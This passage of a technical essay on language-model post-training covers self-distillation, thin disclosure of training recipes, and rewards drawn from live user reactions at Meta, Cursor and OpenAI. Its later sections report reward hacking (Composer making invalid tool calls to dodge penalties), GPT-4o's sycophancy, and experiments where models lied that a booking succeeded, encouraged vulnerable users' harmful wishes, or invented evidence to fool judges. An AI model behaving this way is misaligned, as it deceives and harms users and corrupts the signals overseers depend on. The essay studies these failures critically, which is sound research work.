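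$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

$\pi$ is the share of responses that show the habit, and $L$ is the log-odds of $\pi$. $g$ is how many standard deviations higher these responses score than the alternatives, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that the team fitted on one run. For the same $g$, $\pi$ changes about 25 times as fast when half the responses show the habit as when 1% do. A related formula for the reward predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

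This is why the team introduced some behaviours during SFT. For example, its model almost never admitted that it didn't know a fact, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. The SFT data for this skill was about two-thirds admissions of ignorance and one-third correct answers. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the model was more likely than not to be right.

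### Preferences without pairs

The last training stage of the smaller Apertus model uses distillation without a specialist. The model answers a prompt, and a judge writes feedback on how the answer could better follow the Apertus charter, a public statement of the values the model should uphold. The same model then processes its answer again with the feedback in its context, which shifts its probabilities for each token. The student, which isn't given the feedback, trains to match the shifted probabilities. The stage used 8,354 safety prompts and took two hours.

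Rezaei and colleagues apply the same idea to rubrics, showing the list of criteria to the teacher but not the student. Averaged over four small models, this self-distillation raised scores on medical questions by 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On science questions, self-distillation gained 4.9 points and GRPO 4.5. The researchers treat differences this small as a tie. But self-distillation needed no calls to the judge, while GRPO made about a million on the medical set alone. With a stronger judge, GRPO scored higher than self-distillation in some settings.

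A published recipe can omit a stage because of a configuration error, as happened with Apertus's charter stage. The released 70-billion-parameter model doesn't include the stage because in tests it made the model worse, most visibly at maths. After the release, the team traced the damage to mismatched tokenizer settings between two training runs. Until then, a reader could reasonably have blamed self-distillation and concluded that it harms large models. With the settings corrected, the stage raised charter alignment by 2.4%, lowered chat performance by 1.2% and left most other skills unchanged.

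The same recipe also leaves tool-use tasks out of the reinforcement learning stage because the servers that hosted the tools couldn't keep up, which the team calls a compromise. When a report lists only the methods used for the released model, readers can't tell whether a missing method gave poor results, broke for technical reasons or was never tried.

### What the largest companies disclose

The Apertus team at least explained its omissions. The long model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on capabilities and safety tests. They rarely give the prompt sources, the origin of the pairs or the optimiser, so none of these companies' current models has enough published detail to fill a row in the table. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its summary that post-training "results in improved performance on measures of factuality and adherence to desired behavior",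 but did not explain how. Openly released models are often little better documented. Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest usually come without their data, code or recipes.

Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those merged by on-policy distillation, but his slides cite no OpenAI document, so the claim is his informed opinion. He also shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, with the later quarters projected. If that is even roughly right, most of the money now spent on post-training pays for experiments whose results outsiders can't read.

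## Evidence from live users

Paid annotators mostly judge answers to questions they didn't ask. A company with a popular product could instead learn from its users, who write prompts about things they care about and react to the answers for free. The prompts would match real use exactly, and the responses would come from a recent version of the model.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Some signals are deliberate, such as a thumbs up, while others are by-products of using the product. Each can rise without the answers getting better:

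| Signal | What the developer records | How it could rise without better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A good or bad label on one response | The model agrees with the user |
| Emoji reaction | Whether the user added one | The model is warm or says goodbye |
| Accepted code suggestion | Whether the user pressed a key to accept | The model suggests only obvious code |
| Continued conversation | Whether the user replied | The first answer was incomplete |
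| Return visit | Whether the user came back later | The user becomes dependent on the chatbot |

Most users see one answer per prompt, so these signals seldom produce preference pairs. A developer can train on the labels for single answers with KTO, train a reward model to predict them, or assign each outcome a fixed reward and use a policy gradient.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta built a reward model from heart emojis, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, 100,000 hearts take about 100 million messages to collect. With $s = 1$ for a heart, $s = 0$ for none, and $p$ for the predicted chance of a heart, the loss is

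$$\text{loss} = -s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

The loss treats the lack of a reaction as a negative label, although most people who like an answer probably just move on. Single labels also depend on the context as well as the answer, whereas paired comparisons hold the context fixed. A user who has just said thank you may add a heart to almost any reply, so a reward model can predict hearts fairly well by detecting cheerful users.

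To test how much the lack of pairs matters, the team took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept one random response from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the comparisons. However, random selection makes good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt, which removes the confusion between a good answer and a happy user. Hearts from live users aren't balanced this way, so the confusion remains.

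### Meta's live experiment

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. It sampled four responses per prompt and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty, so it didn't use PPO. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta assigned users to them at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

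| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in the heart reward model's average score | – | 18% | 33% |
| Rise in hearts from live users | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well beyond what chance would explain. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because it amounts to about 1,097 hearts against 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19%. That calculation treats prompts as independent, but one user can send many. If repeated prompts from the same users raised the variance by just 17%, the 9.7% rise would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

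Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness in the aggressive version, but only the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores is meaningful. The difference here is 0.25, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The policy's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also said goodbye at the wrong time, answering one user's gibberish with "bye" turn after turn. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% rise.

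The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A new user whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both add more hearts and stay longer. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so more hearts could mean shorter conversations. The team left optimising for retention to future work.

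The reward model was better at predicting changes in hearts from live users. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team advises using it to approve releases only alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

### Training on accepted code

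Programmers give a less emotional signal. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the company's own account of training it on users' responses. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, making a suggestion earns on average

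$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. No reward model is needed, but the policy gradient requires samples from the current policy. Cursor therefore released a new version to users and collected their responses before each training step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the main gain was fewer interruptions.

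RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. Under this rule, a suggestion is recorded as rejected even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

In March 2026, Cursor reported extending the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. In a live A/B test, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't check the company's claims.

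Cursor's account of failures is more informative. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as failures and changing the reward for edits.

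Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live use, because real users who want to get something done will notice it. This is plausible for exploits that interfere with the user's task, such as a broken tool call, but live use doesn't protect against exploits that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of that kind to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new GPT-4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", then gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

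The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.7. With a 20% weight on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.54 to 0.46. With a 40% weight, the flattering one wins by 0.52 to 0.48. OpenAI hasn't published its weights and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

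It is also not entirely clear from the posts what was new. The first describes thumbs feedback as part of how OpenAI generally teaches its models, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward based on that feedback. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the data in another way before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, thought this was the first reward of its kind and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions to the episode.

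Before the launch, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't flag sycophancy explicitly, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

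OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs up had a good chance of passing whether or not its advice was sound. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on benchmarks that didn't measure the problem.

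The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that it would treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop using rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

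### Simulated users who can be manipulated

A controlled experiment that trains a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had language models play the users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on conversations that these simulated users had rated highly or poorly.

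In one scenario, a user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users talk about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and rate the model highly if it encourages them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

The team then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario respond this way. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else suitable advice. Average approval would hide this behaviour. If approval among the 2% rose by 30 percentage points, overall approval would rise by 0.6 points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

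Standard safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety data improved scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

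The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a weakness, but the researchers built that weakness into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues claim only that some minority of real people might give such feedback, and they describe one of their four scenarios, about advice on risky choices, as unrealistic. Real feedback is also much sparser, so the signal would be weaker than in the simulation. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted to one message in a thousand, Meta's 100 million messages would contain about 2,000 reactions from them, which might still be enough to learn from.

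### Paid participants who had to spot errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Participants, who earned more for correct judgements, had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program:

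| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People became more confident in the models even though accuracy barely changed. The story model learned to invent convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that participants tried.

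Much of this result is now in dispute. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-wrote the paper on simulated users, examined the code for their 2026 ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models weren't given the stories at all. The reward models therefore couldn't score answers for correctness, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. In the critics' reruns, PPO produced models that gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

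They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text. The critics tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. On the programming task, they found that about 30% of problem descriptions were cut short, but they didn't retrain the model.

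*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, includes a reply from the original team. The team defends leaving out the story as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text. That argument describes a well-run labelling project poorly, since such a project would give its judges the source. It fits live users better, because someone who asks a chatbot about a long document often hasn't read it. But a deployed model can usually read the document, whereas the model in this experiment mostly couldn't.

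The paid participants were looking for errors and had a financial reason to find them, which probably made them harder to fool than a user glancing at an answer. But users can sometimes try out the advice and learn that it was wrong. The policy also had no information about the participants, whereas a chatbot with a memory of past conversations can adapt its answers to win a particular user's approval.

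### Real prompts, hasty judgements

Live traffic is most useful for the first of the four choices, where the prompts come from. Developers can use these prompts without treating users' reactions as the reward. They could generate pairs of responses with the current model and, with users' consent, send them to careful judges. The data would still be fresh and realistic, and the model wouldn't be rewarded for whatever gets a quick heart reaction.

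Users' reactions are more useful as labels when they reflect an outcome. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its quality than whether the programmer liked the explanation, though a bug can go unnoticed for weeks. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour, and Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback. The outcome of career or relationship advice may take years to emerge, and the chatbot's developer will usually never learn it.

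These reports provide little evidence on whether PPO is necessary. Meta trained its model to imitate the best of four samples, Cursor used policy gradients, and the simulated experiment used KTO. Under all three methods, models learned to raise the reward in ways their developers didn't want, so changing the optimiser is unlikely to solve the problem. None of the teams compared a model trained on users' reactions with one trained on careful judgements of the same prompts. That comparison would show how much quality is lost by using live feedback for its convenience.
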